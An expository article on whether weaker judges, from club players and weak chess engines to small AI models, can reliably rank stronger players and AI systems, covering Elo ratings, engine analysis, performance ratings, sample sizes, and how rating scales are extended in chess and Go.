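# Can weaker judges reliably rank players and AI systems stronger than themselves?

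## What it means to rank someone stronger than yourself

Ranking players or AI systems means putting them in order of ability. The judge doing the ranking may be a person, a set of opponents, a chess program or an AI model, and is often weaker than those it ranks. For example, a club player might judge which of two grandmasters is better, a tournament might rate a newcomer by her games against opponents she mostly beats, and researchers might use a small AI model to compare the answers of larger ones. Much of the evidence on whether such rankings are reliable comes from chess, where players have numerical ratings and programs of very different strength can analyze the same recorded moves.

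In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, used the chess program Crafty to rank the world champions by the quality of their moves. Crafty's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength in chess, was about 2620, and many of the champions were stronger. According to Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, readers objected that such a weak program could not produce a useful ranking, and some suspected that it would favour players of about its own strength. Guid and Bratko answered that even considerably weaker programs tend to give similar rankings. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta were less sure, writing in *Chess Performance Benchmarking* that Crafty's ability to rank stronger players is "counterintuitive and needs to be justified".

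### Four different tasks

Part of the dispute comes from running together four things that a judge might do:

- put agents in order (A is stronger than B);
- measure the gap between them (A would take three-quarters of the points from B);
- place them on an absolute scale, one that means something outside the group (A finds the best move nine times in ten);
- tell whether one particular move or answer is right (A's 23rd move was a mistake).

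A judge can order players correctly and still fail at the rest. Guid, Pérez and Bratko (2007), in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?*, used a small model to show how. Three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions. The judge is a program that finds it in 70%, and it credits a player whenever their moves match. Every position also has ten inferior moves, and a player or judge who misses the best move picks one of the ten at random, independently of everyone else.

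A player can then earn credit in two ways: player and judge both find the best move, or both fall for the same bad one. Write *p* for the player's true share of best moves, *q* for the judge's, and *N* for the number of inferior moves. The share of moves that earn credit is

credited share = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *N*

For the strongest player this comes to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10, or 63.3%. The other two get 56.6% and 49.9%. The order is correct, and the player who is exactly as strong as the judge is not favoured. But the gaps between players have shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6.7, and all three figures are far too low.

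The judge is least reliable on single moves. The strongest player departs from the judge's choice in 36.7% of positions. In 27% of all positions (0.9 × 0.3), the player has found the best move and the judge has missed it, so nearly three-quarters of the "mistakes" the judge finds in this player's games are the judge's own. For the weakest player the figure is about 42%. Any one mistake the judge reports is therefore less likely to be real when the player is stronger, but the judge still ranks the players correctly.

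The formula also shows that a judge needs little skill to rank players in the right order. The credited share rises with *p* whenever *q* is greater than 1/(*N* + 1), so with eleven moves to choose from, the judge only has to do better than random guessing. However, a judge that finds the best move in only 20% of positions would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 1.2 points, and would need far more moves to distinguish that gap from luck.

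All this assumes that the judge and the players make mistakes independently. A fourth player who copied the judge's play exactly would find the best move only 70% of the time but get credit for every move, and so would come first. Shared errors can thus overturn an order that a weak judge with independent errors would get right. In the model, a player who is as strong as the judge but doesn't share its errors causes no such problem.

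The difference between order and absolute level also appears outside chess. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three AI models score the work of nine AI systems on real scientific requests. The judges broadly agreed on the order, though not on which system came first. They also disagreed on whether none, one or two of the systems produced work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. A ranking can also be correct when every candidate is bad. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) warns that rankings from pairwise comparisons do not detect such "collective incompetence".

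### Results, moves and opinions

A judge can work from game results, from the moves, or from someone's opinion of the play, and these place very different demands on the judge.

The rules of chess determine the result of a game, so an arbiter who plays badly can still recognize checkmate and record the win. But measuring how much stronger one player is requires opponents who can win or draw some games against that player. If they lose every game, the results rank the player above them but don't show how far above. Results also accumulate slowly, because each game produces only one.

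A game provides many more moves than results. Regan and colleagues estimate that an average game of about 40 moves leaves about 25 usable decisions after the analyst excludes memorised openings and moves played once the outcome was clear. They estimate that the statistical advantage over a single result is a factor of five, which fits the rule that precision grows with the square root of the number of observations. But someone has to grade each decision, so the judge needs some skill at the game, and its errors must not happen to coincide with those of one particular player. Forced moves also give no information about the person who played them.

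When no rule settles the outcome and no program can grade the steps, as with an essay or a research report, rankings have to rely on opinions. A person or an AI model compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. This method is the hardest for a weak judge, who must recognise quality they could not have produced and avoid mistaking a confident manner for it.

### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system that turns results into ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will score. In the logistic version, which Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, sets out, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

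*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. For a difference of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so *E* is 1/1.316, or 76%. For 400 points it is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which gives nearly the same results for these differences, 76% and 92%.

The same expected score can come from different combinations of wins, draws and losses. Seventy-six points from 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

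Inverting the formula gives the rating difference for a given score: *D* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)). A score of 75% corresponds to about 191 points. A perfect score makes the denominator zero, so the difference has no finite value. FIDE treats it as indeterminate and enters a notional 800 points.

The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings. If everyone's rating rose by 1,000 points, every prediction would stay the same, and FIDE describes the scale as "an arbitrary one". A rating therefore has meaning only inside a rating pool, the group of players who play one another and share a scale. Elo ratings give the order of players and the gaps between them. They resemble an absolute scale mainly because the pool of tournament players is large and its benchmark ratings are familiar.

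Regan lists those landmarks. Chess players call someone a master from a rating of about 2200. The international master title requires 2400, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Very few people have passed 2800, and Magnus Carlsen set the record of 2882 in May 2014. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Carlsen still led the world list in December 2026, but with a rating of 2804, 12 points ahead of the next two players. Under the formula, a champion rated 2800 would score about 74% against an opponent with Crafty's rating of 2620, provided both ratings came from the same pool. The best programs are now rated far above 3000.

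### How an engine grades a position

An engine is a chess program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. It measures advantage in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth roughly one pawn. In the classical design that Regan describes, each piece has a base value: 3 to 3.5 pawns for a knight or bishop, about 5 for a rook, and 8.5 to 10 for a queen. The program then adjusts the total for features such as king safety and piece mobility.

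This kind of count misleads if the opponent is about to capture something, so the engine looks ahead. Search depth is the number of half-moves it looks ahead, where a half-move is one turn by one side. The engine evaluates the position at the end of each line of play and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself.

Suppose that White can either capture a pawn or retreat. If White captures, Black's two possible replies lead to positions worth +1.2 and −1.0 from White's point of view. If White retreats, Black's replies lead to +0.3 and +0.5. An engine that searches one half-move deep chooses the capture because it wins a pawn. At two half-moves, the engine scores each move by Black's best reply, so the capture is worth −1.0 and the retreat +0.3. It therefore retreats, and its evaluation is +0.3.

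The same numbers can also be used to grade a human player. Someone who makes the capture chooses a move worth −1.0 when +0.3 was available, an apparent error of 1.3 pawns. The mean of these differences over many moves is the player's average deviation. It measures distance from the engine's choices, which may be wrong.

Chess programs usually play better when they search deeper. Guid, Pérez and Bratko cite a 1982 experiment in which Ken Thompson found that searching one half-move deeper added more than 200 rating points. Later researchers found that the gain shrinks as depth increases.

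An engine's evaluation is normally an estimate, however deep the search. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, but the exact tables that Regan describes cover only positions with up to seven pieces. Engines give different evaluations for positions with more pieces. Guid and Bratko compared ten programs on one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca, each at a depth of 12 half-moves. The evaluations ranged from +0.20 to −0.35. Five programs put one side ahead, four put the other ahead, and one gave exactly zero.

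A single engine can also change its choice of move as it searches deeper. In a 1961 world championship game against Mikhail Botvinnik, Mikhail Tal moved a knight to c7 on move 23 and went on to win. Guid, Pérez and Bratko had Crafty search the position at every depth from 2 to 12 half-moves, and it chose Tal's move only at depth 12. An analyst who stopped at depth 11 would have recorded the move as an error. Such misjudgements can average out over thousands of moves, but that doesn't help an analyst judge a single move.

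### Comparing two rankings

To find out how well a judge ranks, one compares its order with an order that there is independent reason to trust. Rank correlation puts the agreement on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). Remeli and Hardt use Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of candidates:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's distance, (1 − tau)/2, is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Random ordering gives a distance of 50% on average.

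Take five players whose true order is A, B, C, D, E. They form ten pairs.

| Judge's order | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall's tau | Kendall's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | none | 1 | 0% |
| B, A, C, E, D | A–B, D–E | 0.6 | 20% |
| C, A, B, D, E | A–C, B–C | 0.6 | 20% |
| E, D, C, B, A | all ten | −1 | 100% |

The two middle rows have the same score, although one judge has only swapped neighbours and the other has put the third-best player on top. Remeli and Hardt point out that the same weakness affects longer lists, where moving the best of ten models down to sixth place lowers the score exactly as much as swapping five pairs of neighbours. Another common measure, Spearman's rho, uses the squared differences in rank and gives the two judges different scores, 0.8 and 0.7. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list, so anyone who mainly wants to know which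 player is best has to check that separately.

With only five players, one more reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2, so a high value from a short list is weak evidence. Checking a judge's ranking is harder when there is no trusted order to compare it with. Game results provide one for chess players, and accuracy provides one for AI models that answer questions with known solutions. Otherwise, researchers can only compare judges with one another, and judges with the same blind spots can agree closely on a wrong order.

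## Rating a stronger agent by its results against weaker opponents

Weaker players can judge a stronger one by the results of their games against it. The tester has the new agent play opponents with known ratings, then calculates what rating would explain its score. Chess federations rate newcomers this way, and AI researchers do the same with chess programs.

### Finding the rating

The result is a performance rating. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, defines its exact value as the rating at which the expected score equals the actual score. If the opponents have ratings *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and *E*(*D*) is the expected score of a player with a lead of *D* points, the tester looks for the *R* that satisfies

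*E*(*R* − *r*₁) + *E*(*R* − *r*₂) + … = points scored

The left side rises steadily with *R*, so trial and error will find the answer.

A common shortcut for calculating a player's performance rating is to add the rating difference that matches the player's percentage score to the average rating of the opponents. Elo gives the example of the grandmaster Lajos Portisch, who scored 10.5 points from 15 games at Wijk aan Zee in 1975. His opponents' average rating was 2527. His score of 70% corresponds to a rating difference of 149 points, so his performance rating was 2676.

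The shortcut of averaging the opponents' ratings fails when the opponents differ widely in strength. Suppose a newcomer scores 15 points from 20 games, ten against players rated 2400 and ten against players rated 1600. The opponents' average rating is 2000, and a 75% score corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so the shortcut gives the newcomer a rating of 2191. But even a player rated 2200 would be expected to score only 12.1 points, 2.4 against the stronger group and 9.7 against the weaker. A player would need a rating of about 2407 to have an expected score of 15. Elo therefore recommends the exact method when the opponents' ratings span more than 600 points.

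### Perfect scores

As with the Elo formula, a perfect score has no finite solution, because raising *R* always improves the fit to the results. Two agents that win all their games also rank equally, even if one is much stronger. This is an extreme case of saturation, the point above which a judge gives stronger and weaker agents about the same score.

Federations get around the problem by adding imaginary draws to a player's results. FIDE gives each new player two draws against opponents rated 1800, and the English Chess Federation adds one draw. The rating depends heavily on the convention used. If a newcomer beats ten opponents rated 2000, FIDE's two draws give a rating of 2368, which FIDE then reduces to 2200, its maximum for initial ratings. Adding FIDE's notional 800 points for a perfect score to the opponents' average would give 2800 for the same results.

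A perfect score does support a lower bound on a player's rating lead. If we ignore draws, a player with a lead of 183 points has a 5% chance of winning ten games in a row, so ten straight wins are reasonable evidence of a lead at least that large. A hundred straight wins raise the bound to about 607 points. Neither result sets an upper bound on the lead.

### How many games it takes

Even without a perfect score, weak opponents make it expensive to tell two strong agents apart. Suppose that the agents are 100 points apart and that each plays *n* games against opponents of the same strength. Call their expected scores *E*₁ and *E*₂. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the variance of a single result is *E*(1 − *E*), and the difference between the two percentage scores has a standard error of

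√( [*E*₁(1 − *E*₁) + *E*₂(1 − *E*₂)] / *n* )

For the expected difference to equal two standard errors, the number of games must be

*n* = 4 × [*E*₁(1 − *E*₁) + *E*₂(1 − *E*₂)] / (*E*₂ − *E*₁)²

When the opponents are as strong as the weaker agent, the two agents' expected scores are 0.500 and 0.640. The variances add up to 0.480 and the squared difference between the expected scores is 0.0196, so each agent has to play about 98 games. The table repeats the calculation for weaker opponents.

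| Opponents' rating, relative to the weaker agent | Expected scores | Games for each agent | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50.0% and 64.0% | 98 | 49 and 35 |
| 200 points lower | 76.0% and 84.9% | 156 | 37 and 24 |
| 400 points lower | 90.9% and 94.7% | 375 | 34 and 20 |
| 800 points lower | 99.0% and 99.4% | 3,310 | 33 and 19 |

The last column shows why the test takes so many games. When the opponents are much weaker, nearly all the information comes from the games the agents lose, and the tester needs a few dozen losses whatever the gap. Against opponents 800 points weaker, the less able agent loses about one game in a hundred. Each further 400 points makes the test about ten times longer.

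If a test has just enough games to make the expected difference between two agents equal to two standard errors, the weaker agent will finish ahead only about 2% of the time, but the measured difference will be less than two standard errors in about half of such tests. Raising the expected difference to three standard errors takes 2.25 times as many games.

Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make results vary less. If the agents dropped points only by drawing, the tests against much weaker opponents would need roughly half as many games. Small gaps would still take many games to confirm. Confirming a 12-point lead at two standard errors would take about 6,700 games per player even against level opponents, or half that number if half the games were drawn.

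### Errors that more games do not remove

The calculation above assumes that the Elo formula predicts scores correctly at every rating gap. Among human players, it overestimates the favourite's score. Mark Glickman, who designed the Glicko rating system, traced this to uncertainty in the ratings, and Regan's *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018) sets out the argument. The curve of expected scores flattens as the lead grows, so the favourite loses more when the true lead is smaller than the ratings indicate than it gains when the true lead is larger by the same amount. The favourite's average score therefore falls below the formula's prediction.

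Errors in the ratings of weak reference opponents can lead a tester to rate a strong agent too low. Suppose the opponents are all rated 2000, but half have a true rating of 1800 and the other half 2200. An agent whose true rating is 2400 will score 97% against the weaker half and 76% against the stronger half, or 86.5% overall. The Elo formula converts 86.5% into a lead of 322 points, giving the agent a rating of 2322, which is 78 points too low. Playing more games makes the tester more confident in this rating but doesn't correct the error.

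In large collections of games, stronger players also score less than the Elo formula predicts. According to Regan, players with a 200-point lead score about 72%, while the formula predicts 76%. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, examined 1.54 million games from FIDE's records and found that favourites with a lead of exactly 400 points scored 88.2%, compared with 92% in FIDE's table. Multiplying every rating difference by five-sixths made the predictions match the results. The discrepancy was larger in later games. Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, counted 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 in which players rated in the 1900s met players rated in the 1400s. The favourites scored 86.6%. FIDE's rules predicted 92% because they treated any gap above 400 points as 400. Without this cap, FIDE's table gives about 96% for a gap of 500.

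Sonas attributes the problem to a rating pool that has become too stretched out. He doubts a new table would fix it, because the ratings would adjust to it and the mismatch would return.

Testers cannot apply the five-sixths correction to chess engines, because engine results depart from the formula in the opposite direction. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared human tournament games with nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. Human underdogs did better than the formula predicted, while engine underdogs did worse. Uncertain ratings cannot fully explain this difference, because more precise ratings would bring underdogs' results down to the prediction but not below it. A tester who rates an AI system against engines therefore has to check how well the formula predicts results between those engines.

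The far end of the curve matters most when the opponents are very weak, and it has caused problems in chess ratings. Under FIDE's 400-point rule, a grandmaster gained at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points in September 2025 from 11 wins over players rated as low as 1800. FIDE abolished the rule for players rated 2650 and above from 1 October.

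The new rule may overcorrect. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports Sonas's figures for 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%. At that rate, a grandmaster would typically score 12.5 points from 13 such games. Under the old rule, the expected score was 12, so the grandmaster would have gained 5 rating points. Under the new rule, the expected score is 13 when the gap exceeds 735 points, so the grandmaster would lose 5. Sonas suggests that a limit of 500 or 600 points would have matched the results better. Since December 2024, FIDE has stopped counting some rapid and blitz games with a gap of 600 points or more, according to its *Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations* (2024).

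### Accidents and the skill of beating weak players

Lopsided matches also magnify the effect of rare failures on ratings. Suppose a program loses 1% of its games to crashes or dropped connections, regardless of opponent. Against equally strong opponents, this lowers its measured rating by about 3 points. Against opponents 800 points weaker, it cuts the program's score from 99% to 98% and its measured lead from 800 points to 678. Even a perfect player with that failure rate could not show a lead of more than 798 points.

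FIDE does not count games that a player forfeits without making a move. Testers of AI systems need a similar rule for crashes, which may have nothing to do with chess ability. They have to set the rule before the test begins, since a few disputed games can decide the ranking. Occasional blunders should count because they do reflect chess ability, but a rating from lopsided matches mostly measures how often they occur.

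Beating weak players may also be a different skill from doing well against strong ones. A cautious player might draw with grandmasters and with some club players, while a risk-taker beats the club players and loses to the grandmasters. A tester who used only club players as opponents would rank the risk-taker higher.

Artificially weakened engines make this problem worse. Researchers often use Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, at a reduced skill level. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that the lower levels make Stockfish choose an inferior move at random more often, but do not limit how far it looks ahead. The lowest level is rated about 1320 and level 5 about 2204, though these figures vary with the hardware, the version and the time allowed. A program good at punishing sudden blunders could do better against weakened Stockfish than against a human with the same rating, who makes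 different mistakes.

### One network with two ratings

A performance rating is on the scale of the reference opponents' rating pool, and only games between two pools can show how their scales line up. Lai (2015) noted in *Giraffe* that engines and players with official FIDE ratings had not played each other often enough to establish an accurate relationship between their ratings. Scales can also differ in how far they spread players out. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, one contributor put the engine Zahak at about 2400 in blitz (fast chess) on the website Lichess and at 3270 on a rating list for engines, although it had more processors on Lichess. This evidence is anecdotal, but the same difficulty arose in a controlled project.

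*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes neural networks trained to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move. The networks play the move with the highest predicted value and do not search ahead. The largest, with 270 million parameters, earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2299 in 228 games, almost all against bots (accounts run by computer programs), and a rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans only.

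If both numbers were on one scale, the 596-point difference would mean that the network could score 97% against itself. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. With opponents near its own level, the standard error for samples of this size would be about 25 points. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Humans tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but bots play on. The network had trouble finishing won games, because its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. It could switch between winning plans without completing any of them.
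- Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups form separate pools whose ratings may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and bots may punish them more severely than humans do.

Ruoss and colleagues did not test how much each factor contributed. Separate pools would mean that part of the difference comes from the rating scale. The other two explanations concern how the network plays, and would make it a stronger opponent for humans than for bots even on a perfectly calibrated scale. The network already had some help finishing won games. When its top five moves all looked completely winning and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, it played Stockfish's choice.

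The network was also rated 2299 in the team's internal tournament, but this does not confirm its lower rating, the one against bots, because the team set the tournament scale to match it. They call the network grandmaster-level based on its games against humans, and they say the description holds only against human opponents.

### What the tester has to choose

Opponents as strong as the agent give the most information per game. A test against opponents 200 points weaker needs only about 60% more games, but at 400 points it needs nearly four times as many, and the errors from flattening and accidents are also larger. It therefore makes sense to use the strongest opponents whose ratings are well established. If none of them is close to the agent in strength, a chain of intermediate opponents can link them to it, though errors may build up along the chain.

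The opponents should also vary. If there is only one, any error in its rating carries over in full to the agent's rating. With 16 opponents whose ratings are each off by about 60 points, the error in their average is about 15 points, provided the errors are independent, which they would not be for 16 versions of one engine. The opponents should also differ in style, because agents can beat one another in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), which a single rating for each agent can't represent.

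A tester who only wants to know which of two agents is stronger can more simply have both play the same opponents the same number of times. The agent with more points then gets the higher rating, whatever the opponents' ratings are. Errors in the opponents' ratings can still distort the two agents' ratings and the gap between them, but cannot reverse their order. Both agents should also play White equally often, because moving first was worth about 35 rating points in Berg's human games and 39 in the engine games.

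Such a schedule is hard to arrange on open websites. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), humans were 13% of one network's opponents in ordinary blitz and 76% in a chess variant called Horde, so its ratings in the two games came from very different mixtures of players. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports so few weak bots on Lichess that the weaker programs it tested played the same ones repeatedly. After the opening, the tested programs also always chose the same move in a given position, which often led to repetitive games. Near-copies of a game add little information, so testers usually vary the openings. For the internal tournament, Ruoss and colleagues took their openings from a standard encyclopaedia.

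The number of games needed depends on the smallest rating difference worth detecting, and halving that difference quadruples the number. Elo asked for at least 30 games before treating a rating as established, and his table gives a standard deviation of about 52 points after 30 games. That is precise enough to place a club player, but not to separate two close rivals. If two agents each play 300 games against opponents 800 points weaker, one can be expected to lose about three games and the other about two. Those results would show that both agents are far stronger than their opponents, but not which agent is better.

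## Carrying a rating scale beyond the best human players

The best chess engines beat every human so consistently that ordinary games against people no longer show how much stronger the engines are. To rate such an engine on the human scale, testers have to play it against intermediate opponents, have versions of the same program play each other, or remove some of the engine's pieces until humans can compete. People have tried all three methods for decades, and the resulting ratings often differ by hundreds of points.

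### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose the best human is rated 2800 and an engine is really 800 points stronger. A tester places three programs between them at 200-point intervals, which makes four links, and runs 100 games for each link. If every game ends in a win or a loss, each measured gap has a standard error of about 41 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error for the whole chain is √(4 × 41²), or about 82 points.

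A bias that affects every link in the same direction accumulates. If each 200-point gap is measured as 220, the engine's rating will be 80 points too high after four links, and more games will not correct it. The tester can look for bias by matching players two links apart. Two gaps of 200 points imply that the top player will score 91% against the bottom one, and a very different score would mean that the gaps don't add up as the Elo formula assumes.

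The rating scale is usually least certain where it connects humans to programs. Regan estimates that the notable human–computer games played under standard tournament conditions over 40 years number in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any one version of a program. A dozen games between equally strong players give a standard error of about 100 rating points, or somewhat less if many are draws. That error carries over to every rating further up the scale, however many thousands of games the engines play among themselves.

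### Forecasts from self-play

Ken Thompson's figure of about 200 rating points per extra half-move came from matches between copies of his chess machine Belle, with one copy searching a half-move deeper. According to Regan, a follow-up experiment with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. Each pairing played only 20 games, so the estimated gain from one extra half-move had a standard error of about 90 points, too large to establish that the gain was shrinking. Ernst Heinz later had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 half-moves, with at least 1,050 games in each match, enough to show diminishing returns with 95% confidence.

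In 1990 two groups from Carnegie Mellon University drew opposite conclusions about how much deeper search could improve chess machines. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built the machine Hitech, ran their own self-play experiments and warned that projections of the gain from deeper search had repeatedly been too high. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce world-championship play "in any foreseeable time". By Regan's account, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) projected in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that a successor to their machine Deep Thought, with a basic search of 14 or 15 half-moves and much longer searches along critical lines, would reach a rating of 3400.

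Deep Thought's rating was unusually well tied to the human scale for its time. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports a rating above 2650 on the US federation's scale over 25 consecutive games. Regan gives its rating as 2552 and notes that the US and FIDE scales have drifted apart.

Its successor, Deep Blue, lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in 1997. The winning score corresponds to a rating lead of 58 points, so even if we give Kasparov his peak rating of 2851, Deep Blue performed at only about 2910 in the rematch. Six games leave an uncertainty of 100 points or more. In a 1998 chart that Regan cites, Hans Moravec rated Deep Blue lower, at 2700 to 2750 with a search of 13 half-moves. Regan concludes that the machine fell between the two projections.

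Neither forecast was tested under the conditions it assumed. Berliner's group had assumed that chess knowledge would stay the same, but Deep Blue's designers also improved how it evaluated positions. Hsu's group had assumed one or two more half-moves of search than Moravec's chart shows. At 200 points per half-move, that difference would account for 200 to 400 points of a shortfall that was at least 650 points by Moravec's figures. The rest suggests that gains measured in self-play did not fully carry over to games against Kasparov.

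This is plausibly because two copies of one program evaluate positions in the same way, so the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds and a little more. That small advantage can decide game after game. A human opponent may understand a position in ways that neither copy does, and searching one half-move deeper often won't make up for that.

### What fixes the numbers on an engine list

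Modern engine rating lists are based on far more games than these early forecasts were. Their maintainers collect results of games between engines and use a program to find the ratings that best fit those results. The results determine only the differences between ratings, so the maintainers must also choose a reference point, for example by assigning a fixed rating to one engine or to the average of the list.

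Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) compares two rating lists for chess engines. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) rated the latest version of Stockfish at 3226, Komodo at 3224 and Houdini at 3192. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) put versions of all three above 3400. Regan considers the TCEC numbers closer to the human scale, but games between engines can't show whether he is right. Even if an engine list had the right starting point, its ratings could be more or less spread out than those on the human scale.

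In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own FIDE strength at about 1100 and took Stockfish 14's rating to be 3549. The Elo formula then gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning. If Stockfish's rating were 200 points lower, the chance would be about one in 420,000. Nobody could play enough games to tell which figure is closer to the truth, and titotal thought the real chance of winning was probably the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

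### Self-play ratings in Go

A self-play rating scale for Go programs can drift far from one tied to human play. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a Go forum user, chut, asked why the program Leela Zero had reached about 12,000 when a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo was at 4,700. Another user explained that DeepMind tied its scale to a known human level, while the Leela Zero project set random play at zero and built its ratings up from self-play. Leela Zero's rating therefore came from adding up a very long series of comparisons that included no human players.

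Such chains can also pick up a bias from the way projects choose new versions. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, adopted a new network during training only if it scored above 55% in 400 games against the current best. A network with no real improvement would pass that test about 2% of the time. If DeepMind had calculated ratings by adding up the winning margins from these tests, every lucky pass would have raised the scale by at least 35 points. DeepMind avoided this by using separate games for its ratings.

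AlphaGo Zero received a rating of 5185 in DeepMind's final tournament. AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, received 4858, and AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, received 3739. The researchers included the games against Lee and another professional, Fan Hui, in the calculation, noting that self-play would otherwise have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high.

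The internal results fit these ratings quite well. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points, compared with 327 in the ratings. The evidence from outside opponents is much less precise. *Truth From Zero?* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans, which would place Master roughly 1,200 above them. Master did win all 60 of its online games against top professionals, but a lead of about 516 points would have given it a 5% chance of doing so. These games therefore confirm that Master was much stronger than the professionals, but they don't show whether its lead was 600 points or 1,200.

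DeepMind also measured strength by handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker Go player has on the board at the start. Andy Okun, reporting from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, wrote that AlphaGo Lee could give three stones to the version that beat Fan Hui, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. In DeepMind's ratings, the first gap is 595 points and the second is 1,119, so three stones correspond to almost twice as many points at the higher level.

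David Silver, the project's lead researcher, cautioned that these stones might not convert directly into handicaps against humans. One reason, according to professionals, is that AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead, so a copy that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up. A human with the same start might defend the lead better.

### What a missing piece is worth

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without one or more pieces. If an engine without a knight scores 50% against players rated 2600, its full-strength rating should be 2600 plus the value of a knight in rating points, though that value depends on who is playing.

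Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has spent years testing engines at odds, gives estimates that titotal quotes:

| Stronger player | Weaker player, with an extra knight | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 900 | 200 points |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points |

Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so starting with an extra one matters less to them. Kaufman estimates that an extra knight adds about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master. But no human is 1,000 points stronger than an international master, so that figure has to come either from games against engines or from extending the trend. If it comes from engines, the calculation is circular, because it uses engine ratings to find an engine's rating. The trend also shows no sign of levelling off at 1,000.

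titotal's own experiment seems to contradict the pattern. Against Stockfish on its strongest setting on Lichess, titotal lost only one of ten games with an extra queen and won two of four with two extra bishops. With an extra rook it took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. titotal explains that a rook stays in its corner for much of the opening, so Stockfish can attack as if the sides were level. From these results the blogger calculated that an amateur with an extra queen plays at about 3900. A queen would then be worth some 2,800 points to a player rated 1100.

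An engine trained to give odds can be much harder to beat than an ordinary engine giving the same odds. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has networks trained to start without particular pieces. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman estimated that a human needed a FIDE rating of about 2350 to break even with its queen-odds version in blitz. An 1100-rated amateur had beaten Stockfish easily with the same extra queen. The time limits may have differed, but the engines also play differently. An ordinary engine looks for the best moves against a perfect opponent, which is little help in a position that a perfect opponent would win. The Leela versions keep the position closed or complicated until the human makes a mistake.

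Handicap results therefore depend heavily on a skill that ordinary engine ratings don't measure. An early report from the project, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put Leela's performance at about 2250 on Lichess's rapid scale when it gave up a queen for a knight. By March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reported a Lichess blitz performance of 2860 at the same odds. The time controls differ, so the 610-point difference is not an exact measure of the gain. Much of the gain came from networks and search settings made for odds games. A tester who assumed a fixed value for the handicap would have attributed that part of the gain to the engine's ordinary strength.

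### Odds matches against grandmasters

Before these networks, grandmasters with an extra knight could usually win or draw against engines. Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The new Leela network then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial match where each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

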